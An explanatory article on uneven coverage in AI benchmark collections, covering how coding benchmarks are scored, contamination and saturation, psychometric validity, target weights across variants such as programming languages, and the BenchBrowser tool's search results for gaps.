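# Coverage gaps in AI benchmark collections: uneven representation of programming languages and other facets of a capability

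## What benchmarks, capabilities and facets are

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks and a rule for scoring a model's answers. Researchers compare many models by their scores on the same tasks, and readers commonly take a high score as evidence of a broad ability, such as coding or world knowledge. The tasks can be much narrower than that ability.

Suppose a model solves 90% of the tasks in a "coding" benchmark, all of which require Python. A team that writes its software in Go has to decide whether to adopt the model. The score is good evidence about similar Python tasks. To apply it to Go, the team must assume that a model good at Python is about as good at Go. That may well be true, since a lot of programming knowledge doesn't depend on the language. But Go has its own conventions for handling errors and for concurrency (running several computations at once), and no task in the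 benchmark tests them. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a search tool for benchmark tasks, gives a similar example, in which one practitioner takes "coding ability" to mean Python syntax and another takes it to mean Go concurrency.

Many people are in the Go team's position. Kulesza (2026) reported in *Results from the 2025 Go Developer Survey* that 53% of the 5,379 Go developers surveyed used AI coding tools daily. When asked about problems with those tools, 53% said their main one was code that did not work. The survey had no comparison group of Python developers, so its results are not evidence that models are worse at Go than at Python.

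### From items to a headline number

In *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) adopt a definition of a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that represent some task or ability and that a community of researchers has taken up as a shared way to compare methods. Each question or task in the dataset is called an item.

HumanEval, from July 2021, is a simple example. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote 164 Python problems by hand to test Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. Each item gives the model the opening line of a function and a short English description of what it should do. One easy item asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, so that 1, 2, 3 becomes 2, 3, 4. A program then runs the model's code in a sealed-off environment against unit tests, which are small checks that compare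 the function's output with the right answer. Items have 7.7 tests on average, and the model solves an item only if its code passes all of them. Chen and colleagues ran the code because comparing its text with a reference solution works badly. Very different programs can do the same job, and wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did.

A model's pass rate is the share of items it solves. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per item, and GPT-3, the general-purpose model it was based on, solved none.

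There is a complication, because models generate text partly at random and may solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Chen and colleagues therefore reported pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. They drew *n* = 200 attempts per item, counted the number *c* that passed, and averaged this quantity over the items:

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

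The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts, picked at random from the *n*, are all wrong. For *k* = 1, the expression reduces to *c*/*n*, the success rate. The score depends heavily on *k*. An item that the model gets right once in 200 tries adds 0.005 to the sum for pass@1 and 0.5 to the sum for pass@100. With 100 attempts per item, the share of HumanEval items solved rose to 70.2%.

Averaging also hides differences between items. Chen and colleagues show three sample problems on which Codex's chances of success were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The mean is about 0.36, which describes none of the three. Because every item counts equally, the weight of each kind of task depends on its share of the items. If a hypothetical benchmark had 80 Python items and 20 Go items, a model that solved 90% of the Python items and 40% of the Go items would have a pass rate of 80%. Without the Go items, its pass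 rate would be 90%. HumanEval has only Python items, so a model's ability to write Go has no effect on its pass rate.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues released *SWE-bench* in October 2023. They thought that problems like HumanEval's, mostly self-contained and solvable in a few lines, were too far from real software work. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on the hosting site GitHub. They kept the 2,294 that were accepted, resolved a reported issue, changed the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass. For each one, the model gets the issue text and the whole codebase, 438,000 lines on average, and has to produce a fix. The human fixes changed about 33 lines on average.

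OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the grading uses two sets of tests. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the model has fixed the issue. The other already passes and should still pass afterward, which guards against a fix that breaks something else. The model has no access to either set, and its score is the percentage of issues it resolves. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96%. By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 items that human reviewers had checked, was 80.9%.

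### Contamination and saturation

Some of a rise like that may come from contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, rather than from better ability. OpenAI compares contamination to giving students the exam questions before the exam. SWE-bench is exposed to it because its items come from public code that many AI developers also use for training. OpenAI tested three leading models, including its own, and got each to reproduce the original human fix or verbatim details of the problem text for some items. It then stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a reference page from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Chen and colleagues had already tried to avoid contamination in 2021 by writing HumanEval by hand, because GitHub held solutions to many existing problem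 sets.

Benchmarks also become less useful as models get good at them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are near the highest level any model has reached. They compared the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in the scores, and found saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. They give HumanEval as one example of a benchmark that saturated quickly.

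Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation of a valid benchmark can mean that models have solved the task. Even then, the Go team would know only that models had solved the Python task.

### Suites, databases and indices

As old benchmarks stop distinguishing between the best models, researchers build new ones, and there are now thousands. Evaluators usually run several together as a suite, store results from many sources in a database, or combine results into an index that gives each model a single score.

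*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest database discussed here, a shared repository with results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks. The results were scattered across papers, leaderboards, blog posts and log files, in 31 different formats. Pooling them requires recording how each test was run, because that can change the score. For example, the model LLaMA 65B has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across academic subjects, because the test was run with different software. The repository keeps both scores and the conditions behind each.

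An index also has to set how much each benchmark counts. The company Artificial Analysis does this by hand. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories that count for 25% each: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The coding category has fewer than 200 items from two benchmarks, one with 132 tasks that call for changes to open-source projects and one with 66 tasks at a computer's command line. The index is primarily in English, and the company reports a separate multilingual index covering 16 languages. The evaluations and their weights also change between versions, so scores from different versions are averages of different things. In a single revision in June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three evaluations, removed one and reweighted the rest.

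The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a statistical model to set the weights. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks and estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that have taken more than one. A model scores higher if it does well on the harder benchmarks, and it needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test, in that it measures a broad ability useful across many tasks rather than performance on specific skills.

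Some evidence suggests that such an ability exists. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order every time. Between benchmarks from different categories, the median was 0.68. So a model that ranks high on one test tends to rank high on others, which supports summarising many tests in one number. This is weaker support for the Go team's assumption, because the correlations cover only existing benchmarks and the order of models, while the team also needs to know how often the code will work. Every model could score 30 points lower on Go than on Python without any change in the ranking.

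Developers publish benchmark scores in model releases, and OpenAI uses them to track progress in autonomous software engineering under its Preparedness Framework, a company policy for managing risks from advanced models. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy about how they use benchmarks. Academic researchers mostly found public benchmarks good enough for following progress. The benchmarks were often inadequate for product and policy work, where a low score could rule out deploying a model but a high score did not guarantee deployment. Some teams wrote their own tests, which were closer to their actual use. Nineteen interviews, all with people in the United States, can't establish how common these views and practices are, but the Go case also suggests caution about high scores.

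Governments have a harder time assembling the evidence. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found no single, comprehensive and continuously updated synthesis of what AI systems can do. They describe their own report as a static snapshot. There is also no widely accepted taxonomy of capabilities, so policymakers have to work with what they call a "patchwork of benchmarks". The report appeared in February 2026, a few months before *Every Eval Ever*. A common database brings scattered results together but doesn't supply a taxonomy, and someone who wants to know what 2,273 benchmarks leave out still needs a way to divide up the abilities they are supposed to measure.

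### Capabilities, facets and variants

A capability is the broad ability that someone takes a score to show, such as writing code. A facet is a respect in which tasks of that capability differ from one another, and a variant is one value of a facet. For writing code, programming language is a facet, with Python, C++, Rust, JavaScript, Java and Go among its variants. For writing stories, genre is a facet, and fantasy, horror and historical fiction are variants. Knowledge of the world has culture as a facet: a question about Hindu deities and a question about American public holidays both call on general knowledge, and a model might have learned a lot about one and little about the other. (Diddee and colleagues, whose code and story examples these are, use "facet" for the individual languages and genres too. Two separate words make it easier to talk about a facet some of whose variants have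 no tests.)

How finely to divide a capability is a judgement, since most of its variants can be divided further. BIG-bench, a large suite of tasks, includes one on Hindu knowledge, but Diddee and colleagues point out that it covers the hierarchy of deities and not the origins of the spiritual texts. Whether that omission is a gap depends on what the user wants the model for.

Each item can also be classified on several facets. A HumanEval item is in Python, is short, and requires writing a new function. A SWE-bench item is in Python, sits inside a large codebase, and requires a repair. From HumanEval in 2021 to SWE-bench in 2023, the size of the task and the type of work changed a lot, but the language stayed the same. If the Go team mostly maintains a large existing system, SWE-bench resembles its work much more than HumanEval does, but neither benchmark contains any Go.

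Variants of a capability can overlap. Diddee and colleagues note that an item relevant to Java programming may be partly relevant to Python programming too. An item that depends on finding the right algorithm probably carries over to Go quite well, but one that depends on knowing a particular Python library probably doesn't.

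## What it means for tests to cover a capability

Psychologists and exam boards faced the Go team's problem long before AI benchmarks existed. A spelling test can include only a few dozen of the thousands of words a pupil may need, but the examiner wants to know whether the pupil can spell all of them. The terms psychologists developed for such cases also apply to benchmarks.

### Content validity

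In the classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), a test has content validity if its items are a sample of a "universe" of items that the investigator cares about. The investigator defines the universe and then samples from it systematically. For a spelling test, the universe might be all the words in a school dictionary. For a coding benchmark, it might be every programming task that a company will give a model next year.

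Defining the universe is harder than sampling from it. Cronbach and Meehl consider it essential that people accept the universe as a definition of what the test measures. If they don't, the investigator has to argue indirectly, from how scores relate to other evidence. Cronbach and Meehl call this construct validation, where a construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or coding ability. AI evaluators rarely have an agreed universe to sample from because there is no accepted taxonomy of capabilities.

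Forty years later, Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* described two ways a test can fail. In "construct underrepresentation", the test leaves out important parts of the construct. In "construct-irrelevant variance", scores depend partly on something other than the construct. For example, a history exam full of difficult prose underrates students who know history but read poorly. Messick thought that every test has both faults to some degree.

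Messick also held that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. HumanEval's 164 items may be a good sample of short Python functions, but they are a poor sample of programming in general. So a benchmark has a coverage gap only relative to the capability someone takes it to measure, and renaming an all-Python benchmark from "coding" to "Python" would remove the gap without changing any items.

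### Other reasons a score can mislead

Adding Go items would fix a missing language, but not several other problems that people easily confuse with a coverage gap. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on the evaluation and safety of language models, treats contamination, saturation and construct validity as separate limits on the conclusions a score can support.

Contamination inflates a score on material that the test covers. With a coverage gap, the Python score may be accurate, but there is no Go score. Newly written Python items would help against contamination but wouldn't test Go. Adding Go items copied from public code would close the gap, though those items might be contaminated.

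A test can also be too easy for the models that take it. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with more items tended to be less saturated, which is consistent with larger tests measuring small differences more precisely. A thousand extra Python items might therefore help an all-Python benchmark distinguish the best models, but the Go team would learn nothing about Go. Conversely, a test could cover twenty languages with tasks so simple that every model solves all of them.

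Convergent validity is the degree to which different tests of the same capability agree. Epoch AI's correlations between benchmark rankings are evidence of convergent validity. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two tests disagree, the correlation alone can't show whether the fault is in one test, the other, or the idea of what they both measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that having many benchmarks for a capability should improve the estimate by the law of large numbers, even if each one has problems. Averaging should reduce errors that vary from benchmark to benchmark, such as mistakes in the answer keys, but it can't fill a gap that every benchmark shares, such as having no tasks in Go.

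Finally, a low score may be correct. If a benchmark contains a sensible amount of Go and a model fails most of it, the score reflects a real weakness. Messick makes this distinction for human exams, where a low score should never come from the absence of something that would have let the person show their competence. By the same reasoning, a gap in Go coverage is no evidence that a model is weak at Go, since the model might be excellent at it.

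### Breadth, balance and target weights

Diddee and colleagues suggest looking for gaps by keeping the capability fixed, varying one facet, and checking which variants the items cover. This check can measure both breadth and balance. Breadth is the number of variants with at least one item. Balance is how closely the shares of items match the weights that the variants should have. A collection with 9,970 Python items and ten each in JavaScript, Java and Go has complete breadth for those four languages, but its balance is poor for almost any user.

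Broad coverage is harder to achieve when tasks are long. Messick describes a conflict between examining a person in depth on a few realistic tasks and covering enough ground to generalise from the results. The coding category of Artificial Analysis's index has 198 fairly realistic tasks, which would be about ten per language if the company spread them evenly over 20 languages.

Balance depends on the target weights, which are the importance someone gives to each variant. For example, a company that works in four programming languages might want to know how well a model will perform, but consult a benchmark collection that is mostly Python.

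| Language | Model's pass rate (*p*) | Share of the company's tasks (*w*) | Share of items in the collection (*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| JavaScript | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Java | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Go | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |

The weights in the table follow real use, and the model's weighted average pass rate is 81.25%. If the company's tasks resemble the test items, the model would solve that share of them. Professional exams have long used weights of this kind. *The Life Cycle of the NCLEX Test Plan*, from NCSBN, the organisation responsible for the US nursing licence exam, describes surveys of thousands of newly licensed nurses, who report how often they perform each activity and how important it is. Every three years, NCSBN uses the answers to review the exam's content. Its *2024 RN Practice Analysis* (2025) covers nurses in Canada as well as the United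 States. An AI company could do something similar with its usage logs.

A test's result can depend heavily on what it counts. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, an economic model of uneven AI performance, Gans (2026) compares an AI model's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are things the model knows, and the long spans between them are where it is unreliable. If the bridge has one span of 2 metres and one of 8, the average span is 5 metres. But someone at a random point on the bridge is on the long span 80% of the time, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Similarly, a test that counts each type of task once can make a model look more reliable than users find it. Gans assumes that users' tasks fall evenly along the bridge. Real users' tasks might cluster where models are already good, in which case the test would make the model look less reliable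 than users find it.

Such clustering is also a problem for weights based on use. In Gans's model, cautious users avoid the tasks on which earlier versions failed, so they never find out that a newer version can do them. A company whose developers gave up using AI for Go would have little Go in its logs, and use-based weights would make Go look unimportant.

Equal treatment gives every variant the same weight. For the invented company, that means 0.25 per language and an average of 76.25%. The case for it is strongest when the variants stand for groups of people with an equal claim to a working product. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, built a measure that can slide between real use and equal treatment. If *n* is the number of speakers of a language, its weight is

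$$w_l = \frac{n_l^{\tau}}{\sum_k n_k^{\tau}}$$

With τ = 1, a language with 100 million speakers counts 100 times as much as a language with one million. With τ = 0.5 it counts ten times as much, and with τ = 0 the two count the same. Most of the language technologies examined scored much higher with τ = 1 than with τ = 0. Those systems are long out of date, but the choice of weighting still matters.

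One weakness of treating languages equally is that the result depends on how the evaluator lists them. Splitting JavaScript into two dialects, for example, doubles its weight.

Weights can also reflect risk, for example by multiplying each variant's share of use by the cost of a failure. Suppose the company's Java code handles orders and its Go code handles payments, so a Java failure costs five times as much as a failure in Python or JavaScript, and a Go failure costs ten times as much. The weights become 0.16 for Python, 0.14 for JavaScript, 0.30 for Java and 0.40 for Go, and the average falls to 72.1%. This figure tracks the expected cost of failures, which a cautious company may care about most, but the cost estimates are often guesses. NCSBN's survey similarly considers importance, since an activity that nurses seldom perform can still be very important.

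In all three averages, high pass rates in some languages can make up for low ones in others. Messick notes the same limitation in the total score of a placement test for algebra students, where strong skills can make up for weak ones. A company that can't accept a pass rate below 70% in any language needs a minimum for each one, because the average can be 81.25% even when the pass rate in Go is 60%.

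No calculation can determine which weights are right. Diddee and colleagues write that which facets to choose and which items are relevant both depend on who is asking. The Go team from the earlier example would put all its weight on Go, so this model's score for that team is 60%.

### From uneven tests to a misleading estimate

The worry about coverage gaps can be put as an argument with three premises:

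1. The items in a benchmark collection concentrate on some variants of a capability.
2. Models' pass rates, or their rankings, differ between variants.
3. Readers take the score to describe the whole capability.

If all three are true, the score may mislead those readers about what a model can do. If any one is false, the argument fails. For example, a model that did equally well in every language would get the same score from any mix of test items. Likewise, a reader who treats an all-Python score as a measure of Python ability alone is not misled.

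The first two premises have to be checked separately for each facet, the first by classifying items and the second by testing models. People who reject the argument often deny the second premise, saying that a model good at Python will be good at other languages too. The premise about readers depends less on the facet, and there has been some separate research on it.

The largest source is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). The team began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Keyword searches, a language model and then human readers narrowed these to 445 papers, each presenting a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each benchmark, a team of 29 experts answered a long list of questions about what it measured, where its items came from and what its authors concluded. The review leaves out benchmarks that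 companies release without peer review.

According to the reviewers, 61.2% of the benchmarks measured a composite phenomenon, one made up of several sub-abilities, and 36.5% measured a single unified one. The sub-abilities of a composite may be different skills rather than facets, which are variants of one skill. One of the reviewers' examples, "agentic capabilities", combines recognising what a user wants with producing structured output. A benchmark for a composite can still easily miss some of its parts. Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) were also contested, which makes it hard to say what a complete set of items would contain.

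Bean and colleagues also asked how authors chose their items. Some used convenience sampling, or taking data that are easy to get, which can leave unintended gaps. For example, questions from a maths exam that bans calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so they are a poor guide to how a model handles larger numbers. It is unclear how common the practice is. The paper's results section reports that 12.3% of benchmarks used only convenience sampling and another 27.0% used it in part, a total of 39.3%, but its recommendations give 27.0% as the overall figure. The reviewers also found it hard to identify how items were sampled. When two of them read the same paper, their answers about sampling overlapped by only 37.8% on average.

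Other authors planned their coverage more carefully. In 55.2% of cases, they at least partly used targeted sampling, defining a space of tasks and deliberately choosing items from it. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, the method closest to what Cronbach and Meehl had in mind.

About half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure. The others gave none, though their benchmarks may also have been valid.

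One result in the appendix counts against the third premise. The reviewers judged that 435 papers made claims consistent with their own definition of what they were measuring, and that only 18 did not. Two reviewers of the same paper agreed on this question 92.7% of the time, far more often than on sampling. The reviewers also recorded 253 benchmarks as aiming at only a subset of the defined phenomenon, 196 as aiming at all of it, and 363 as reporting separate scores for some groups of items. (The first two pairs of counts each add up to slightly more than 445.) So benchmark papers seldom overclaim by their own standards, and many provide a breakdown.

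If a paper defines coding as writing short Python functions and then reports how well models "code", it is consistent with its own definition, but a reader who sees only a leaderboard doesn't see that definition and may misread the results. Bean and colleagues give a milder example in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. They consider it generally valid for problems of that kind but ask for more clarity when people extend the results to logical reasoning.

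Kearns goes further and writes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities. This supports the third premise more directly, but Kearns cites a few papers rather than counting them. Kearns was also the second author of the Bean review, so the two sources are not fully independent. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) adds regulators to the list of readers. Under the EU AI Act, benchmarks will help decide which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk. That makes a misreading more serious, but it doesn't show that regulators misread scores. Some of the product and policy staff whom Hardy and colleagues interviewed already distrusted public benchmarks for their own decisions. The third premise is probably true of many readers, but none of these studies measured how many.

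### How large the error can be

The effect of the first two premises can be calculated. A collection's headline score is the sum of *qp* over the variants. The score that the reader wants is the sum of *wp*. The error is the difference:

$$\sum_i q_i p_i - \sum_i w_i p_i = \sum_i (q_i - w_i)\,p_i$$

For the invented company, the headline score is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.80 + 0.04 × 0.75 = 88.8%. The target value, with weights based on use, is 81.25%, so the headline score is 7.55 percentage points too high. A reader who relies on it would expect about 11 failures in 100 tasks and get about 19.

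The formula also identifies the cases in which uneven coverage does no harm. If the shares match the target weights, every *q* − *w* is zero. If the pass rates are all equal, the error is zero for any shares, because the differences *q* − *w* add up to zero. Errors can also cancel by luck, for instance when a collection has too many items from both the easiest and the hardest variant. In other cases, the error is at most

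$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |q_i - w_i| \times (p_{\max} - p_{\min})$$

The first factor is the share of items that would have to change language to match the target, and the second is the gap between the model's scores in its best and worst languages. Here half the items would have to change and the gap is 30 points, so the error can't exceed 15 points. If the gap were 4 points, the error for the same collection couldn't exceed 2 points.

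The company can't calculate the exact error because it has no pass rate for Go, but it can reweight the languages it has results for. Python, JavaScript and Java contribute 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.75 = 75.25 points. Go has a weight of 0.10, so it adds between 0 and 10 points. If the other three pass rates are exact, the target value is between 75.25% and 85.25%, so the headline score of 88.8% is too high whatever the pass rate for Go is.

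The range is always as wide as the total weight of the untested variants. For the Go team, which puts all its weight on Go, it runs from 0% to 100%, so the collection supports no conclusion without an assumption about how ability carries over. Equal weights over a long list of mostly untested variants also give a wide range. Blasi and colleagues found that established question-answering benchmarks covered at most 17 of the world's roughly 6,500 languages, and their measure in effect counts a language without results as zero. With τ = 0, which weights all languages equally, perfect answers in all 17 would give a score of about 0.3%, the bottom of a range that extends to 100%.

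*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026), a statistics paper with AI evaluation as its main example, distinguishes target weights, which define the quantity to estimate, from shares, which only determine where the data come from. Reweighting can correct for a mismatch between the two, as long as every variant with a positive weight has some data. Statisticians call one form of this post-stratification. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) applies it to a set of rewritten test questions that could contain too many easy ones, because rewriting succeeded more often at some difficulty levels than at others. The correction groups questions by models' average performance and gives each group the weight it had in the original set.

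Reweighting makes the result less precise, because a few items have to stand for a lot of work. Suppose the collection has 1,000 items: 900 in Python, 60 in JavaScript and 40 in Java. The standard error, a measure of how much a score would vary if someone drew a new set of items in the same way, is about 1.0 point for the headline score. For the reweighted score it is

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{w_i^2\,p_i(1-p_i)}{n_i}}$$

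where *n* is the number of items in each language. Hait gives the same formula in a more general form, for the difference between two models. Over the three tested languages it comes to about 2.1 points, roughly twice as much, and nearly three-quarters of the variance comes from the 60 JavaScript items. Both ends of the range from 75.25% to 85.25% have this uncertainty. The headline score is then only about 1.7 standard errors above the top of the range, so with 1,000 items the company should be less sure that the score is impossible. But the unweighted score is precise about the wrong quantity, and more Python items would only make it more so.

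### When the ranking changes

Uneven coverage can also change which model scores higher, which may matter more than the exact pass rate to someone choosing between models. Suppose model A solves 90% of Python items and 60% of items in other languages, while model B solves 85% and 80%. In a collection with 90% Python items, A leads with 87.0% to 84.5%. If Python makes up 40% of the actual work, B leads with 82.0% to 72.0%. A scores higher only when Python's share is above 80%.

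This happens because B trails by only 5 points in Python and leads by 20 elsewhere. The order doesn't depend on the weights if one model leads in every variant, since any weighted average of positive differences is positive.

Hait's data include a real case of this. They cover 15 older language models on MMLU's 57 academic subjects, each with 100 versions of the prompt. Hait scored the models with subjects weighted equally, with subjects weighted by number of items, and with double weight on 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. Compared with equal weights, the double weighting lowered the top five models' scores by 2.1 to 3.3 points. The order of all 15 models stayed the same.

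By itself this is weak evidence that rankings are robust because, as Hait says, the three sets of weights were deliberately similar. The result for the top two models is much stronger evidence, because Llama-3-70B-Instruct beat Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct in all 57 subjects, by 0.3 to 31.6 points. No weighting of those subjects could put Mixtral ahead, though adding a subject that MMLU doesn't test could.

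## Searching existing test items for each variant of a capability

Estimating the error from uneven coverage requires knowing how many items a collection has for each variant, and benchmarks rarely provide these counts. WinoGrande, for example, tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, but its items have no label for that skill. Reading tens of thousands of items by hand is slow. Some audits sort items into a fixed list of categories, which helps only if the list includes the category the reader cares about. Diddee and colleagues built BenchBrowser to let people describe a capability in their own words and read the test items that match it most closely.

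### How BenchBrowser works

The user starts by typing a need, such as "understanding geopolitical tensions in Southeast Asia". Test items seldom look like that, because they are questions rather than descriptions of skills. So a language model, GPT-5 mini, writes three short test items to search with. For this need, it writes an open question about what drives the tensions, a multiple-choice question about disputes in the South China Sea, and a fill-in-the-blank sentence about ASEAN, the regional association.

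A second model turns each invented item into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near one another. BenchBrowser finds the nearest matches among its stored embeddings of about 70,000 real benchmark items, merges the three sets of results and keeps the most similar. GPT-5 mini then removes results that are obviously off topic. The filter is deliberately loose because the user is meant to judge relevance. A search on the public website takes about five seconds.

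Inventing items first seems to help. When the search used invented items for 50 broad skills, such as creative writing, GPT-5 mini rated 84% of the top 20 results as at least partly relevant, compared with 77% when the search used the original phrase and 65% for an ordinary keyword search.

### Checking the results

Precision, the share of search results that are relevant, was 89% for 58 academic topics but only 56% for 50 everyday applications, such as studying for the SAT. The database may have few items for such specific needs, or the search may miss them, and precision alone doesn't show which.

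The ratings are also generous for broad needs. Diddee and colleagues included a baseline that returned random items, and GPT-5 mini rated 31% of them as at least partly relevant to the skill in question, compared with under 5% for applications.

GPT-5 mini generated the search items, filtered the results and graded them, so a human check matters. Ten people with experience in language processing rated the top 20 results for each of 71 needs. Three of them rated each result, for a total of 4,260 judgments. In the table, a rating of 1 means relevant, 0.5 partly relevant and 0 irrelevant. The last column gives Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement among raters that is 0 if they agreed no more than expected by chance and 1 if they always agreed.

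| Kind of need | Example | Mean rating, people | Mean rating, GPT-5 mini | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic topics | Law | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Skills | Creative writing | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Applications | Studying for the SAT | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Needs with a dedicated benchmark | Counting calories | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Needs suggested by practitioners | Making charts with Matplotlib | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.13 |

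The first three rows make the tool look better than it is, because people checked only the ten needs in each group for which GPT-5 mini had given the highest scores. The fourth row has the biggest gap between people and model. Diddee and colleagues attribute it to six needs for which they had reduced an unusual benchmark to a short phrase, such as "identifying the underlying concept for a given set of items". That explanation is reasonable, but real users will also type short, vague phrases.

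Agreement between the raters was low. One disputed item, judged against the need to learn differential equations, asked in Spanish for the antiderivative of a simple function. One rater reasonably accepted it because solving differential equations requires antiderivatives. Another, also reasonably, rejected it because it tested translation and general maths rather than differential equations themselves.

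For the topics, skills and applications, Diddee and colleagues also chart how often the labels matched. GPT-5 mini matched the majority human label 75% of the time and gave the opposite label ("relevant" versus "irrelevant") less than 3% of the time. Two people gave the same label only about 60% of the time and opposite labels about 11% of the time. The paper says most disagreements were between "relevant" and "partially relevant", which is true between the model and the raters, but such cases make up less than half of the disagreements between two people. The low kappa therefore reflects disagreement about what a need includes as well as differences in strictness.

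### Holding the capability fixed

For the coverage experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed 20 broad capabilities and six variants of each that differ along one facet, such as destination for trip planning or tone for email writing. The full results, however, list 21 capabilities, a few with only four or five variants. BenchBrowser searched for each variant separately. This time a result counted only if GPT-5 mini rated it fully relevant, meaning that a correct answer would strongly imply that a model could help with the user's specific goal.

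The table gives the share of results that passed for three of the capabilities.

| Write a function in… | Share | Write a story: genre | Share | Debug code: type of error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.867 | Fantasy | 0.759 | Syntax error | 0.867 |
| C++ | 0.741 | Science fiction | 0.679 | Runtime error | 0.714 |
| Rust | 0.478 | Mystery | 0.654 | Logic error | 0.690 |
| JavaScript | 0.346 | Romance | 0.625 | Security vulnerability | 0.393 |
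| Java | 0.286 | Horror | 0.583 | Performance issue | 0.357 |
| Go | 0.100 | Historical fiction | 0.517 | Memory leak | 0.269 |

Go has the lowest share of the six languages. The shares vary much less for stories, and even for historical fiction more than half of the results passed. The debugging column may be the most worrying for a company, because the faults with low shares can do serious damage in running software. A syntax error, by contrast, usually stops the program from running, so a developer notices it at once. If the target weights were based on risk, security vulnerabilities would probably count for far more than syntax errors.

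Other capabilities had gaps as well. For translation, the share was 0.600 into Chinese and 0.276 into Arabic. For drafting legal documents, the shares were all low, from 0.385 for partnership agreements to 0.182 for terms of service. The spread there is small only because no variant is well covered, so a capability can look balanced in this experiment and still have little coverage.

### Why the shares are not counts

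The shares for Python (0.867) and Go (0.100) describe short lists of search results. The published figures fit lists of 30 items or fewer (0.741 is 20 out of 27, for example). The Python share is nearly nine times the Go share, but this doesn't show that the database has nine times as many Python items as Go items.

Once a database has enough good items to fill the list of search results, adding more makes no difference to the share of results that are good. Suppose BenchBrowser returns 30 results for every search. A database with 26 good Python items and 3 good Go items could then produce shares of 0.867 and 0.100. A database with 5,000 good Python items and 3 good Go items could produce the same shares if four of the 30 Python results were poor matches. The first database has about nine times as many good Python items as good Go items, and the second has well over a thousand times as many.

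The database includes HumanEval, which alone has 164 Python problems. If all of them are there, a perfect search with a perfect judge would have given Python a share of 1. The missing 0.133 would then be due to errors in the search or the judge rather than a shortage of Python problems.

The six language shares also can't replace *q*, the share of a collection's items in each language, in the formula for the error, because they add up to about 2.8 and the values of *q* can't add up to more than 1.

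The low share for Go is still decent evidence that Go items are scarce in this database, because a search for a function in Go should have found more than a handful if there were hundreds of ordinary Go tasks. But it gives little idea of how scarce they are. That would have required an estimate of recall, the share of all relevant items that a search finds, which Diddee and colleagues report only for the academic topics.

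Small differences between variants also mean little because the lists are so short. A couple of items could account for JavaScript's lead over Java (0.346 to 0.286).

### The keyword control

An embedding model might place some variants in the wrong part of the space, making Go, for example, look scarce even in a database with many Go tasks. To check this, Diddee and colleagues repeated the experiment with a keyword search that returned an item only if it contained the variant's own keyword. They found the same general pattern of well-covered and badly covered variants, and concluded that the gaps come from the make-up of the benchmarks rather than the search method.

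The control makes a fault in the embedding model a less likely explanation for the overall pattern, but it is weaker evidence about particular variants. For example, "Go" is also one of the most common English verbs, so a search for it could return mostly sentences about people going somewhere. The judge would reject these, and the share would be low even if the database had some Go code. The chart of the control results shows only the best and worst variant for each capability, which isn't enough to tell whether this happened.

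The order of the capabilities also changes between the two searches. In Diddee and colleagues' charts, which appear to rank capabilities from highest to lowest best share, legal documents are second from last with the embedding search and seventh of 22 with keywords. Debugging moves from sixth to fifteenth. Both searches show large gaps, but they differ somewhat on which capabilities are well covered.

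### The judge and the database

The keyword control used the same database, and an AI judge still decided what was relevant. Either could have shaped the language results.

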